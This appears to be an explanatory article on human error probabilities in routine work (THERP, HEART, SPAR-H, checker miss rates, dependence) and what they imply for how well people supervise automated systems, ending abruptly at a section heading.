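# Human error rates in routine operation and the supervision of automated systems

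## Human error as a number, and the ways people supervise machines

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people make mistakes at work and how those mistakes affect the systems they run. This branch of safety engineering began in weapons assembly and spread to nuclear power. Its practitioners assign probabilities to acts as small as closing a valve or reading a gauge. Boring (2012) reports in *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* that the usual starting figure for a skilled action is between one error in a thousand and one in a hundred.

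When a machine turns the valve, flies the aircraft or drafts the letter, the person who used to do the task has to notice when the machine gets it wrong. Even if we know that a careful person errs about once in several hundred routine actions, we cannot infer from that how many of a machine's errors the same person would catch, because making an error and failing to notice one are different events. Comparing them requires some vocabulary, most of which engineers and psychologists developed between the 1950s and the 1980s.

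### Counting errors

The basic measure of human error is the human error probability (HEP), the number of errors of a given kind divided by the number of opportunities to make them. If technicians must reopen a valve after each of 1,000 tests in a year and forget three times, the HEP for that step is 3/1,000, or 0.003. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, dropped the older term "human error rate" because some readers took it to mean errors per unit of time rather than per opportunity. Even at 0.003 per action, someone who performs 100 independent actions in a working day has about a 26 percent chance of making at least one error.

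Swain and Guttmann define an error as an action outside the limits a system can tolerate, and they attach no blame to it. An operator who spills coffee on the control room floor has made the same slip as one who spills it on the control panel. Swain and Guttmann call the spill on the floor a "no-cost error" but still want prompt action on it, because only luck kept the coffee off the panel.

An error of omission is a step left out, while an error of commission is a step done wrongly, out of order, or at the wrong time, or an act that nobody asked for. People make both kinds when supervising machines. An overseer who does nothing while a machine goes wrong commits an error of omission, and one who "corrects" an output that was already right commits an error of commission, a false override.

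The human error probability for a given step varies with the conditions, which analysts call performance shaping factors. Some are external, such as the layout of the equipment, the wording of the procedures and the length of the shift. Others are internal, such as skill, motivation and expectation. Two neighbouring switches with nearly identical labels, for example, make anyone more likely to choose the wrong one. Swain and Guttmann attribute most errors in a well-ordered workplace to situational features like this, and remark that people who err unusually often don't last long in the job. An analyst therefore starts from a nominal value, the handbook figure for the task, and adjusts it for local conditions.

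Many errors have no consequences because someone catches and corrects them in time, which is called recovery. An operator turns the wrong switch, sees it at once and turns it back, or a colleague checks a calibration and finds the mistake. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides recovery into detection, indication and correction, so someone must notice the error, report it and put it right. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, distinguish active errors, which set off an accident, from latent errors, which are present but unnoticed in the system beforehand. For example, a valve left shut after maintenance is a latent error until someone needs the water.

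The chance that an error does harm is the chance of making it multiplied by the chance that recovery fails. When a machine does the work, the overseer's role is to recover from the machine's errors.

### Why engineers wanted a number

An engineer who calculates the chance that a system will fail combines the failure probabilities of its parts, including the people who work on it. In a hypothetical system, a pump fails to start once in 1,000 demands, and a technician leaves its supply valve shut once in 100. Water fails to arrive about 11 times in 1,000, and the technician accounts for ten of those failures. A calculation that covers only the pump underestimates the failure rate by a factor of about eleven, and nothing in it shows that the technician was left out.

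Analysts at Sandia, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, were estimating the effect of human error on a weapon system by about 1953. In November 1962 Alan Swain, a psychologist there, led a symposium on quantifying human error at the annual meeting of the Human Factors Society, and introduced an early version of the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Boring counts THERP as the first formal method in the field. Kelly and Boring, however, date the first symposium to 1964, in Albuquerque.

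Swain (1963), in *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis*, sets out the procedure in five steps. The analyst defines the system failure of interest, lists every human operation that affects it, estimates an error probability for each operation, works out what each error would do to the system, and then recommends changes and repeats the calculation. Ranking the operations by how much damage they contribute, rather than by their error rates alone, shows where a change would help most.

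The hard part was estimating the individual probabilities. In one worked example, a radio operator reads a typed five-digit number to a pilot twice. Swain took success probabilities from tables compiled by the American Institute for Research. The entries for reading (number of digits, legibility, size of type) multiply to 0.9985, and those for speaking multiply to 0.9994. The product of the two is about 0.998, which gives a human error probability (HEP) of 0.002. Adding a second operator to monitor the first reduced the HEP to 0.0003, assuming the monitor would miss 15 percent of mistakes.

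Those tables were based on error rates from laboratory experiments, which the compilers scaled down to roughly 0.8 percent of their original size to allow for the difference between the laboratory and the field. One reason for the difference, according to Swain, is that university experimenters often make a task hard on purpose so that errors occur often enough to study with few subjects. Any estimate that uses this correction depends heavily on it, because it changes the rates more than a hundredfold. In comparisons with some factory assembly and inspection work at Sandia, the predictions were off by a factor of three or four at most, and Sandia claimed no accuracy better than a factor of five.

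Swain defended the rough figures by arguing that, without them, engineers with no training in human behaviour would make their own guesses, or the equations would continue to assume that people make no errors, as most then did.

The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) tried to calculate the risk of serious accidents at commercial nuclear reactors, and Swain and Guttmann did its human reliability work. According to one of its appendices, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Failure Data* (1975), results accurate to about an order of magnitude were enough for assessing risk. Even with estimates this rough, human error probabilities stood out as larger than the failure probabilities of components, and in a number of cases they dominated the result for a whole system. One reactor design had four redundant service water pumps that an operator had to switch on. An operator who failed to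 start one would probably fail to start the rest. Because of this link between failures, which analysts call dependence, the spare pumps gave much less protection than their number suggested.

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after its operators misread their instruments. Swain and Guttmann published a draft of their handbook in 1980 and the final version in 1983. According to Boring, it became a central part of how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission judged plant safety. Swain told Boring that the data tables "were not written in stone", and he was disappointed that so little research had followed to replace them.

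### Skill, rule and knowledge

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, who had discussed reactor applications with Swain as early as 1969, complained in a 1983 paper that pressure for predictions had led to "premature attempts" to quantify human performance. He wanted separate models for different kinds of work, and proposed three levels of behaviour.

Skill-based action runs without conscious control once a person has formed the intention. Examples are riding a bicycle and much of a practised operator's handling of familiar controls. In rule-based action, the operator recognises a situation and follows a stored rule or procedure for it. People use knowledge-based action when no known rule fits the situation. They have to form an explicit goal, reason from a mental model of the system, and test a plan in thought or by trial. The levels interact, and a task can move from one to another as a person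 gains practice.

Mistakes also differ by level. In the lecture slides *Rasmussen*, Johnson lists ordinary variability of performance at the skill level; misjudging the situation, applying the wrong rule or misremembering the right one at the rule level; and incomplete or incorrect knowledge at the knowledge level.

The Three Mile Island accident shows how hard it can be to move between levels. Rasmussen quotes an operator who told Congress that he had interpreted a high gauge reading through the emergency procedure, and so concluded that there was too much water in the system. The reactor was actually losing coolant through a stuck valve. Another operator described the crew trying to work out which procedure applied, when nobody had written one for what was happening.

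All this limits what we can infer about supervision from the figure of one error in several hundred. The figure describes practised actions, such as flipping a familiar switch, mostly at the levels of skill and rule. An overseer may spend hours at those levels, approving one sound output after another, and Rasmussen says of the skilled performer that "the man looks rather than sees." The fault that matters may then be one that no procedure covers, and an error rate for practised actions is weak evidence of how well anyone would diagnose it. Lisanne Bainbridge made the related argument in 1983 that automation leaves people the tasks designers could not automate.

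### Four ways to supervise a machine

"Human oversight" covers at least four arrangements, and a miss means something different in each. Swain and Guttmann use separate models for several similar tasks: checking another person's work, scanning displays, answering alarms and inspecting a plant on foot.

In the simplest arrangement, a person must approve each output before it takes effect. For example, a doctor signs a report drafted by software, or a programmer approves each command an AI coding tool proposes. A miss is a faulty output that the person approves. Misses are easy to count because every output requires a decision and every decision is recorded.

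Errors are harder to measure when someone is watching a running process. A pilot monitoring an autopilot or an engineer watching a chemical plant gets no prompt to decide anything, and may have nothing to do for hours. Here a miss is a fault that the overseer fails to notice and act on in time to prevent harm. Because the watching is continuous, there is no natural way to count the times the overseer was right not to intervene.

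When a system has an alarm, the machine detects the fault, and the operator has to notice the signal, work out what it means and respond. If a real fault sets off the alarm and the operator ignores it, silences it, or reacts too late or in the wrong way, the operator has missed the fault. A fault that triggers no alarm should be counted as the alarm system's miss, not the operator's, although the fault gets through in both cases. Anyone quoting a detection rate therefore needs to specify whether it covers the operator alone or the operator and alarm together.

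An auditor checks a sample of outputs, usually after they have gone out. Suppose a company reviews 50 of every 1,000 answers its chatbot gives to customers. The reviewer may miss a bad answer among the 50, but nobody checks the other 950, so on average at least 95 percent of the faults escape however careful the reviewer is. Auditing is therefore a poor way to stop any particular error, but its usual purpose is to estimate the fault rate or expose a pattern that someone can fix.

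### Hits, misses and false alarms

An overseer can avoid every miss by rejecting everything, so counting misses is not enough. Signal detection theory, which grew out of radar research in the mid-twentieth century, also counts hits, false alarms and correct rejections. In the invented example below, a machine produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of them faulty, and a person approves or rejects each.

| | Faulty outputs | Correct outputs | Total |
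|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer rejects | 16 (hits) | 49 (false alarms) | 65 |
| Overseer approves | 4 (misses) | 931 (correct approvals) | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The fault rate is 2 percent. The overseer's detection rate, or hit rate, is 80 percent (16 out of 20). The false alarm rate is 5 percent (49 out of 980), and a false alarm that changes or blocks a correct output is a false override. Overall accuracy is a bad guide because this overseer makes the right call 94.7 percent of the time, while someone who approved everything unread would be right 98 percent of the time without catching any faults.

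These counts depend on the overseer's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell faulty outputs from correct ones, and on their response threshold, which is how suspicious an output must look before they reject it. The standard measure of sensitivity, written d′, is z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a distance from the mean of a normal curve, in standard deviations. For the table this gives 0.84 − (−1.64), or about 2.5. An overseer who could not tell the two kinds apart would score zero. The formula assumes, as an approximation, that suspicion follows a normal curve of the same width for both kinds of output.

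Suppose the same overseer, with the same sensitivity, is pressed to stop holding up good work. The overseer raises the threshold for flagging an output until false alarms fall from 5 percent of correct outputs to 1 percent, or about 10 outputs. The hit rate also drops, from 80 percent to about 56 percent, so the overseer now misses 9 of the 20 faults.

Swain and Guttmann describe the same behaviour in factories but call it inspector flinching. An inspector of pressure vessels who worries about safety may reject sound welds that are close to the limit, and one who worries about production may pass welds slightly below it. An inspector's HEP measures only how often faulty welds get through, not how many sound welds the inspector rejected to achieve it.

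## Handbook error rates for routine tasks

Most of the figures that engineers quote for slips in routine work come from a few sets of tables. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 included a short list of general error rates, and Swain and Guttmann's THERP handbook gave far more detail. In the mid-1980s J. C. Williams published a quicker alternative, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), in which the analyst picks one of nine generic types of task. SPAR-H, which dates from 1995 and which analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission use, has only two starting values, one for diagnosis (all the thinking a task requires) and one for action. Reliability engineers also use a rule of thumb with rates that rise by factors of ten, from one error in 10,000 to one in ten.

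| Method | Task | Nominal HEP | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| THERP (1980 draft) | Omit a step: check-off list, up to 10 items | 0.001 | 0.0005–0.005 |
| | Omit a step: check-off list, more than 10 items | 0.003 | 0.001–0.01 |
| | Omit a step: no check-off, up to 10 items | 0.003 | 0.001–0.01 |
| | Omit a step: no check-off, more than 10 items | 0.01 | 0.005–0.05 |
| | Do a written step wrongly (commission) | 0.003 | 0.001–0.01 |
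| Reactor Safety Study | Operate a switch that looks unlike the right one | 0.001 | – |
| | General error of commission, such as misreading a label | 0.003 | – |
| | Omit a step in the middle of a procedure | 0.003 | – |
| | Omit an item whose status the control room does not display | 0.01 | – |
| HEART | A. Totally unfamiliar task, done at speed | 0.55 | 0.35–0.97 |
| | B. Change a system's state in one attempt, without procedures | 0.26 | 0.14–0.42 |
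| | C. Complex task needing much understanding and skill | 0.16 | 0.12–0.28 |
| | D. Fairly simple task, done fast or with scant attention | 0.09 | 0.06–0.13 |
| | E. Routine, practised, rapid task needing little skill | 0.02 | 0.007–0.045 |
| | F. Change a system's state by procedure, with some checking | 0.003 | 0.0008–0.007 |
| | G. Very familiar task, ideal conditions, expert and motivated person | 0.0004 | 0.00008–0.009 |
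| | H. Respond to a system command with an accurate automated aid | 0.00002 | 0.000006–0.0009 |
| | M. Anything that fits no other type | 0.03 | 0.008–0.11 |
| SPAR-H | Diagnosis | 0.01 | – |
| | Action | 0.001 | – |
| Rule of thumb | Complicated, non-routine task | 0.1 | – |
| | Routine task that needs care | 0.01 | – |
| | Routine, simple task | 0.001 | – |
| | Simplest possible task | 0.0001 | – |

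The THERP rows come from the 1980 draft of the handbook. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) quotes the final 1983 edition. The two values that can be compared, 0.001 per step for a short written procedure and 0.003 for a long one, match the draft.

*A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) describes the handbook's bounds as a judgement about where the middle 90 percent of error probabilities would fall across all the situations in which people do the task. A range of 0.001 to 0.01 therefore covers both good and bad plants and technicians. The bounds look like confidence intervals, but nobody calculated them from a sample.

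Error rates for "routine" tasks vary widely. In HEART, an expert with time to correct mistakes (type G) errs four times in 10,000, while someone doing a practised job quickly (type E) errs once in 50. An overseer who clicks through hundreds of approvals a day seems closer to type E, or even type D, than to type G. Anyone who applies the figure of one in a thousand to that work implicitly assumes favourable conditions.

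### What the lists assume

According to the THERP values, a check-off column cuts omissions to about a third if people use it properly, ticking each step as they finish it and before starting the next. The Reactor Safety Study's analysts saw plant staff do several tasks and then tick them all together. Swain and Guttmann put the chance of this kind of misuse at 0.5, with bounds from 0.1 to 0.9, and some reviewers of the draft called even this too optimistic.

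People may also ignore the procedure altogether. The draft estimate of this probability is 0.3 for maintenance and 0.05 for the control room. Swain and Guttmann partly blame the way procedures are written. They say a skilled technician finds it "boring and offensive" to read through so many words to find the few that matter.

The estimated chance of forgetting a spoken instruction rises steeply with the number of items to remember. It is 0.001 for a single item. With two items, the chance of forgetting any given one is 0.003, with three it is 0.01, with four 0.03, and with five 0.1. Writing the items down brings the chance back to 0.001 for each.

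The estimate also depends on what people see as their job. Swain and Guttmann estimate that maintainers who have to return valves to their normal positions after a repair leave an untagged valve in the wrong position 5 percent of the time, even with a written list to tick, because they see their job as fixing the equipment and treat the valves as an afterthought. That is more than ten times the estimate for a step on a long check-off list. The same could be true of an overseer whose main job is to get work finished, though the handbook has no figure for that.

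All these values assume that the written procedure is correct. In one simulated emergency, a highly skilled operator spent several minutes running between control panels to find a critical switch because the procedure gave the wrong four-digit number for it. Swain and Guttmann estimated a 0.003 chance that a procedure writer leaves out an item they meant to include. They had no way to estimate how often a procedure omits something its writer never thought of.

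### A list of 20 steps

Suppose a technician works through a 20-step list and uses its check-off column correctly. The chance of omitting any given step is 0.003. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one omission is

1 − (1 − 0.003)^20 ≈ 0.058,

or about 5.8 percent. Without the check-off column the rate per step is 0.01, and the same calculation gives about 18 percent. If people misuse the column half the time, and misuse is as bad as having no column, the technician will leave something out on about 12 percent of lists.

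These results are much less precise than they look because the handbook's bounds are wide. The bounds imply that between 2 and 18 percent of lists with a check-off column will have an omission, compared with between about 10 and 64 percent of lists without the column.

Swain and Guttmann assume that steps are independent unless they are obviously linked, as when one step is to adjust a control and the next gives the reading that should result. In practice omissions may cluster, for example when an interruption makes the technician lose their place and skip three steps at once. Clustering does not change the average of 0.06 omitted steps per list, but it means that fewer lists contain an omission and that those lists have more omitted steps. This is more dangerous for some systems, because the skipped steps may include both a safeguard and its backup.

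The tables are also coarse because the handbook has only two classes of list, short and long. The estimated chance of an omission is about 1.0 percent for a ten-step list with a check-off column and 3.3 percent for an 11-step list, though the extra step surely doesn't triple the risk. An analyst who split the 20-step list into two lists of ten would cut the estimate from 5.8 percent to 2.0 percent, whether or not the technician did any better.

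### Where the numbers came from

The Reactor Safety Study had little data on errors in nuclear plants. When it found records for a nearly identical task, it used the error rate unchanged. For example, it adopted a rate of 0.01 from British experience, in which people left a large manual valve in the wrong position after about one non-routine operation in 100 if its position could be seen only by looking at the valve itself.

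They split most other tasks into what the operator sees, decides and does, and looked for existing data on each part. They also interviewed plant staff and watched them work. Two specialists then separately estimated each error rate to the nearest power of ten, and their estimates agreed every time. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds because there were only a few plausible answers and both specialists worked from the same task descriptions and photographs.

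One of their estimates bears directly on supervision. They watched a technician who had done a long calibration procedure so often that he knew roughly what each reading would be, and who rarely found one out of tolerance. They judged that such a technician would "see" a bad reading as a good one about once in 100 times. This figure was a guess, but the technician's situation is the same as that of someone who watches a reliable machine.

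Swain and Guttmann used much the same approach on a larger scale. Bell and Swain explain that most of the handbook's values are extrapolated from work outside nuclear plants, such as military and industrial tasks, that involves similar cues, decisions and responses. They list the shortage of recorded error rates as a source of uncertainty and tell analysts who find better data to use it instead.

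The reports plants filed when something went wrong were of limited use for estimating error rates. Swain and Guttmann cite a study of almost 1,000 such reports on maintenance, testing and calibration, 24 percent of which mentioned no written procedure. To calculate an error rate from that figure, they would have needed to know how many jobs technicians did without a procedure, including those that went well, and nobody had counted them.

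Some of the adjustments are based on even less evidence. Swain and Guttmann estimate that a better page layout, with one instruction per line and the check-off column beside the step number, would cut errors to a third. They extrapolated this from a single study published in 1969.

The later tables borrow from the earlier ones, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right. Boring and Blackman trace SPAR-H's value of 0.001 for an action to the switch error in the Reactor Safety Study and to several THERP entries with the same value. Swain worked on both the Reactor Safety Study and THERP, so the matching values in all three sources may come from a single judgement.

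HEART has a more independent origin, but Williams never released all the data behind its adjustments. A later review of about 35,000 papers, done to update the method, found usable data in only 175. Most of those data were consistent with the original values for the generic tasks, which is some reassurance.

### Adjusting for stress and other conditions

A nominal value applies only under the conditions it was meant for. For THERP, Bell and Swain list these as normal plant operation, optimal stress, no protective clothing, average administrative control, adequate light and comfort, and qualified staff with at least six months in the job. When conditions are worse, the analyst multiplies the nominal value by a factor from another table.

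According to Boring and Blackman's account of the final handbook, heavy stress multiplies the error rate on action tasks by up to five for a skilled person and up to ten for a novice. For the technician with the 20-step list, the chance of omitting each step rises from 0.003 to 0.015, and the chance of omitting at least one rises from 5.8 percent to about 26 percent. A novice under the same stress has a 0.03 chance of omitting each step and omits at least one step on 46 percent of lists.

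The Reactor Safety Study assumed higher error rates for the first minutes of an accident. After a large loss of coolant, it set the general error rate at 0.9 after five minutes, 0.1 after 30 minutes and 0.01 after several hours. It expected operators to do nothing for at least the first minute because they would not believe their instruments. It also cited a theory that under severe time pressure the error rate doubles after each failed attempt to correct an error. An operator with an initial error rate of 0.2 would go to 0.4, then 0.8, and be certain to fail on the fourth attempt.

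The same analysts held that too little stress also does harm, so they assigned a high error rate to passive inspection. They assumed no such penalty in the control room, because the work there seemed demanding enough and nobody they met seemed bored.

In HEART, the analyst starts from the generic task and then picks from a list of 38 error-producing conditions, such as inexperience or low morale. Each condition has a maximum effect, and the analyst judges what proportion of it applies. The multiplier for each condition is

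(maximum effect − 1) × proportion + 1.

In a common teaching example, an inexperienced operator isolates a bypass route at a plant that may soon close. The task is type F, with a nominal error probability of 0.003, and the analyst makes the following judgements.

| Condition | Maximum effect | Proportion | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperience | 3 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Needs a technique opposite to the usual one | 6 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
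| Misjudges the risk | 4 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| Conflicting objectives | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Low morale | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.12 |

Together these multiply the nominal value by about 90, to 0.27. The analyst's judgement has therefore affected the result far more than the table of generic tasks has. If a second analyst thought the need for an opposite technique applied only half as strongly, that multiplier would fall to 3.5 and the result to 0.16. Multiplying the factors also assumes they act separately, yet an inexperienced operator is probably more likely than most to misjudge the risk.

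Analysts using SPAR-H, which has eight performance shaping factors, can also count one influence twice. A complex task takes longer, for example, so an analyst might penalise it for both complexity and lack of time. In *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011) advise adjusting only for the real obstacle, unless each factor is a problem in its own right.

Boring and Blackman report that SPAR-H's developers took many of its multipliers from THERP and filled the gaps with judgement. The developers found little evidence on how much being unfit for duty affects performance, so they chose a cautious multiplier of 25. For poor teamwork they chose 10, by analogy with poor training. The multipliers below one, which lower the estimated error rate when conditions are unusually good, have no direct link to THERP or to any data. The developers kept their effect small to avoid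 giving good conditions too much credit.

### Pressing the button and deciding to press it

SPAR-H's separate nominal values for diagnosis and action matter for oversight because most oversight is diagnosis. Whaley and colleagues explain that the action value, 0.001, covers only simple acts such as pressing a button or turning a dial. Because most human failures in a risk model involve more thought than that, Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to include diagnosis by default and to justify any decision to leave it out. With both included, the nominal chance of failure is about 0.011, of which diagnosis contributes 0.01.

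The value of 0.001 is a fair estimate of how often someone reviewing a machine's output makes an error of action, such as meaning to click "approve" but hitting "reject". It does not cover errors of diagnosis, in which the reviewer decides on the wrong answer.

Even an error rate of 0.01 may be too low for a person reviewing software output. Boring and Blackman trace that figure to THERP's estimate for a control room crew that has 30 minutes to diagnose an abnormal event after an alarm. THERP's estimated chance of failure falls from 1.0 within the first minute to 0.01 at 30 minutes and 0.001 at one hour. A reviewer often has only seconds, and no alarm to signal a problem. The handbook values don't come from this kind of work, so they can't establish its error rate, but they give no reason to expect one as low as 0.001.

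### How low an estimate can go

Multiplying small probabilities soon gives results too small to believe. The Reactor Safety Study considered a technician at one plant who might use the wrong setting to calibrate four racks of equipment in a shift. It put the chance of the initial mistake at 0.01. The second rack would then also seem to need a large correction, which should make the technician suspect the test rather than the equipment. The study put the chance of missing that clue at 0.01, and used the same figure for the third and fourth racks. Multiplying the four figures gives a one in 100 million chance of miscalibrating all four racks.

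The analysts did not use that figure. They had a rule against any human error probability below one in 100,000. They wrote that experience, including "the observation of 'the impossible'", had made most specialists sceptical of lower values for all but the simplest acts. British analysts call such a minimum a human performance limiting value. SPAR-H also has one, which is applied in the last of the five steps that Whaley and colleagues describe.

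A floor makes sense because the calculation for the four racks treats each missed clue as independent, but a technician who is ill or has misunderstood the procedure may miss all of them for the same reason. Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer only if the analyst has accounted for every such cause. If the calculated risk is one in 100 million, an overlooked cause that occurs just once in a million shifts would make the estimate too low by a factor of about 100.

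Claims at this level are also very hard to test. To show with 95 percent confidence that an error rate is below one in 100,000, an observer would need to see about 300,000 opportunities without an error. For someone who performs the task 100 times a day, 220 days a year, that would take more than 13 years.

The lowest nominal error rate in HEART is 0.00002, or one error in 50,000. It applies to type H tasks, in which a person must respond to a system's command with the help of an automated supervisory system that accurately interprets the state of the plant. The rate for following a procedure with some checking is 150 times as high.

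Type H is the only generic task with automation in its description, but its error rate does not fit human oversight of automation. In type H, the machine interprets the situation and the person acts on its advice, so the machine is there to prevent the person's mistakes. The definition also requires the machine's interpretation to be accurate, whereas an overseer is there for the occasions when it is wrong. On those occasions, the habit of following the system, which keeps the error rate low in type H, would lead an overseer to make errors at a high rate.

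### One in a thousand as a threshold

These values are still in use. Gautam, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Logical Interdependencies*, used SPAR-H to study the rules for releasing water from Lake Mendocino, a reservoir in California. They estimated the probability that people would fail to carry out each of 19 rule-governed actions, and treated any probability above one in 1,000 as a sign that the task was harder than routine.

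Six of the 19 exceeded the threshold. The highest probability, 0.24, was for advising the city during an emergency. The rule that the US Army Corps of Engineers determines and directs all releases had a probability of about 0.016. Gautam and colleagues classed it as a diagnosis task, with a nominal value of 0.01, then doubled that for complexity and multiplied by 0.8 for good working practices. The result is 0.016, which a small correction that keeps probabilities from exceeding one reduces to 0.0159.

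A threshold of one in 1,000 is a natural choice for actions because it equals SPAR-H's nominal error rate for them. It is a strange choice for diagnosis, because the nominal rate for a diagnosis task under ordinary conditions is one in 100, ten times the threshold. The threshold therefore partly sorts tasks by type rather than by difficulty.

The results also depend on how diagnosis and action errors are combined. For tasks that need both, Gautam and colleagues multiplied the two error probabilities, which gives the chance that a person gets both parts wrong. At nominal values, that is one in 100,000. They acknowledge that this leaves out cases where only one part fails, but those are nearly all the failures. An operator who makes the right decision but turns the wrong valve has still failed the task. Two of the combined tasks, sending the water release schedule to the city and turning it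 into an operating programme, fell below the threshold. If the calculation had counted a failure of either part, both tasks would have had an error probability of about 0.011 under nominal conditions, well above the threshold.

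## Handbook error rates for checking someone else's work

Supervising a machine is more like checking a colleague's work than turning a valve, and people make errors at a much higher rate when checking work than when doing it. Swain and Guttmann estimate that someone following a written procedure gets a given step wrong about three times in 1,000, and that a colleague checking the work against a list misses such a mistake about one time in ten.

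| What the checker does | Chance of missing an error | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Takes measurements or handles the equipment | 0.01 | 0.005–0.5 |
| Makes a special one-off check, such as watching a novice | 0.05 | 0.01–0.10 |
| Makes a routine check with a list or written procedure | 0.10 | 0.05–0.5 |
| Makes a routine check with nothing in writing | 0.20 | 0.10–0.9 |
| Repeats a check that someone else has already made | 0.5 | – |
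| Reads instructions aloud to a partner and checks the result | 0.5 | – |
| Looks at a tagged valve that a colleague did not fully close | 0.5 | 0.1–0.9 |
| Tours the plant looking for anything unusual | 0.9 | 0.5–0.99 |
| Supervises someone who forgot a spoken instruction | 0.90 | 0.80–0.99 |

The upper bound of 0.5 for hands-on checks comes from the 1980 draft and is probably a misprint for 0.05.

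Checkers catch more errors when they have to take an active part in the check. Someone who takes a new measurement does much the same work as the original technician, so Swain and Guttmann expect nearly the same reliability. By analogy, a reviewer who recalculates a figure in a machine's report should catch far more errors than one who reads the figure and clicks "approve".

As a rule of thumb for valves, when someone operates the wrong valve or turns it the wrong way, the checker's probability of missing the error is ten times the probability of making it, up to a limit of 0.9. The estimated probability of reopening the wrong valve in a group of similar ones is 0.005, so a checker would miss about 5 percent of those mistakes. The handbook gives people little or no credit for catching errors when they check their own work.

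### Evidence from factory inspectors

Swain and Guttmann had no measurements of how often checkers in nuclear plants miss errors. They took the value of 0.10, a judgement, from their own work on the Reactor Safety Study and found no data that called for a change. They halved it to 0.05 for one-off checks, because a break in routine makes people more alert, and doubled it to 0.20 for checks with nothing in writing.

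Some support came from their experience in weapons production and from studies of factory inspectors, who caught between 30 and 90 percent of defects. Inspectors did worst when 1 percent or less of the product was defective, when they had a passive role rather than an active part in production, and when they had to look for several kinds of defect in each unit rather than one or a few well-defined ones. Psychologists now call the tendency to miss rare targets the prevalence effect.

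A miss rate of 0.10 therefore matches that of the best of these inspectors. Swain and Guttmann defend it by arguing that checks in a nuclear plant are usually less passive than assembly-line inspection, and that the checker usually knows what to look for. Where that isn't true, the miss rate could be as high as 0.7, based on their own evidence. Someone who reads through a reliable machine's output looking for any kind of fault works under the conditions in which inspectors did badly.

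In one of the studies, by Harris and Chaney, staff at an electronics plant found 45 percent of the defects in a first inspection and about another 15 percent in each of the next two. After that they found much less, and after the sixth inspection essentially nothing new. If each inspection had offered an independent 45 percent chance of catching each defect, three inspections would have caught 83 percent of them rather than 75. The total was lower probably because some defects are hard for anyone to see, so those missed in one inspection tend to be missed in the next.

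Swain and Guttmann thought even this too favourable to apply directly to a power plant. The participants were experienced inspectors who knew they were in an experiment and took it as a challenge. A second checker in a plant expects to find nothing wrong and may regard the assignment as "make-work".

### Seeing what one expects to see

Checkers miss many errors because they expect the work to be right. A checker who thinks a colleague is reliable can look straight at an obvious error without noticing it. Nakata, in *Improving Human Reliability On Checking*, describes a similar problem with lists of yes-or-no questions. Most items in a workplace are in order, so people get used to answering yes and keep doing so when the answer is no. One remedy is to ask for something the checker can't guess, such as how bright a lamp is rather than whether it is on. Nakata gives practical examples of this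 but does not measure how much it helps.

Evidence that someone has done the work can also mislead a checker. Plant staff hang tags on valves they have moved for maintenance. If an operator tags a valve but does not close it fully, the checker is likely to look only for the tag, so Swain and Guttmann put the chance of missing the error at 0.5. They give no credit for just looking over the paperwork or counting returned tags.

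Distrust has the opposite effect. A supervisor watching a novice may take extra care. An operator checking a maintenance worker's valves misses errors half as often as one checking a fellow operator's, because people check more carefully when the work was done by someone outside their own group.

### How dependence works

The chance that two people both fail equals the product of their error probabilities only when their failures are independent. Swain and Guttmann consider independence very unusual when one person checks another's work. According to Kelly and Boring, the first method that allowed for dependence between operators dates from 1967.

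Someone who adds up a column of figures on a tax return and immediately adds it again in the same direction will probably repeat any mistake, so dependence is high. Adding in the opposite direction lowers it, but a handwritten 3 that looks like an 8 may still cause the same error twice. By the next day the person will have forgotten the sums, so a second check of the arithmetic is effectively independent, but they will probably repeat any misreading of an ambiguous instruction on the form. If an accountant prepares the return from records that contain a believable false figure, dependence is complete, because nothing the accountant does can reveal the error.

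Swain and Guttmann reduced this continuum to five levels. Let N be the chance that the checker would miss an error if nothing linked the two people. Dependence moves that chance some fraction d of the way from N towards certainty:

chance of a miss, given that the first person erred = N + d × (1 − N).

The fraction is 0 for zero dependence, 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate, 1/2 for high and 1 for complete. Simplifying gives the formulas in the table.

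| Dependence | Formula | If N = 0.003 | If N = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.053 | 0.145 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.145 | 0.229 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.502 | 0.55 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the checker's own miss rate, N, is small, it hardly affects the result. Under high dependence, a checker whose N falls from 0.01 to 0.001 still misses about half of the other person's errors. If the model is right, training checkers to be more skilful achieves little while they still trust the person whose work they check. Making their checks more independent of that person would help much more.

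Suppose technicians get a step wrong three times in 1,000 and two colleagues check each step in turn. In 100,000 steps the technicians make 300 errors. The first checker misses one in ten, which leaves 30. An independent second checker would also miss one in ten, leaving three. With high dependence the second checker misses about half, leaving 15. The probability that an error gets through is

0.003 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.00015,

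five times the 0.00003 that independence would give. (The exact formula gives 0.55 rather than 0.5 for the second checker, and a final result of 0.000165.) A third checker makes no difference to the estimate, because Swain and Guttmann give no credit for more than two on a routine task. The same discount would apply to laws that require two people to confirm a machine's result, if the second person knows that the first has already agreed.

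### Choosing a level

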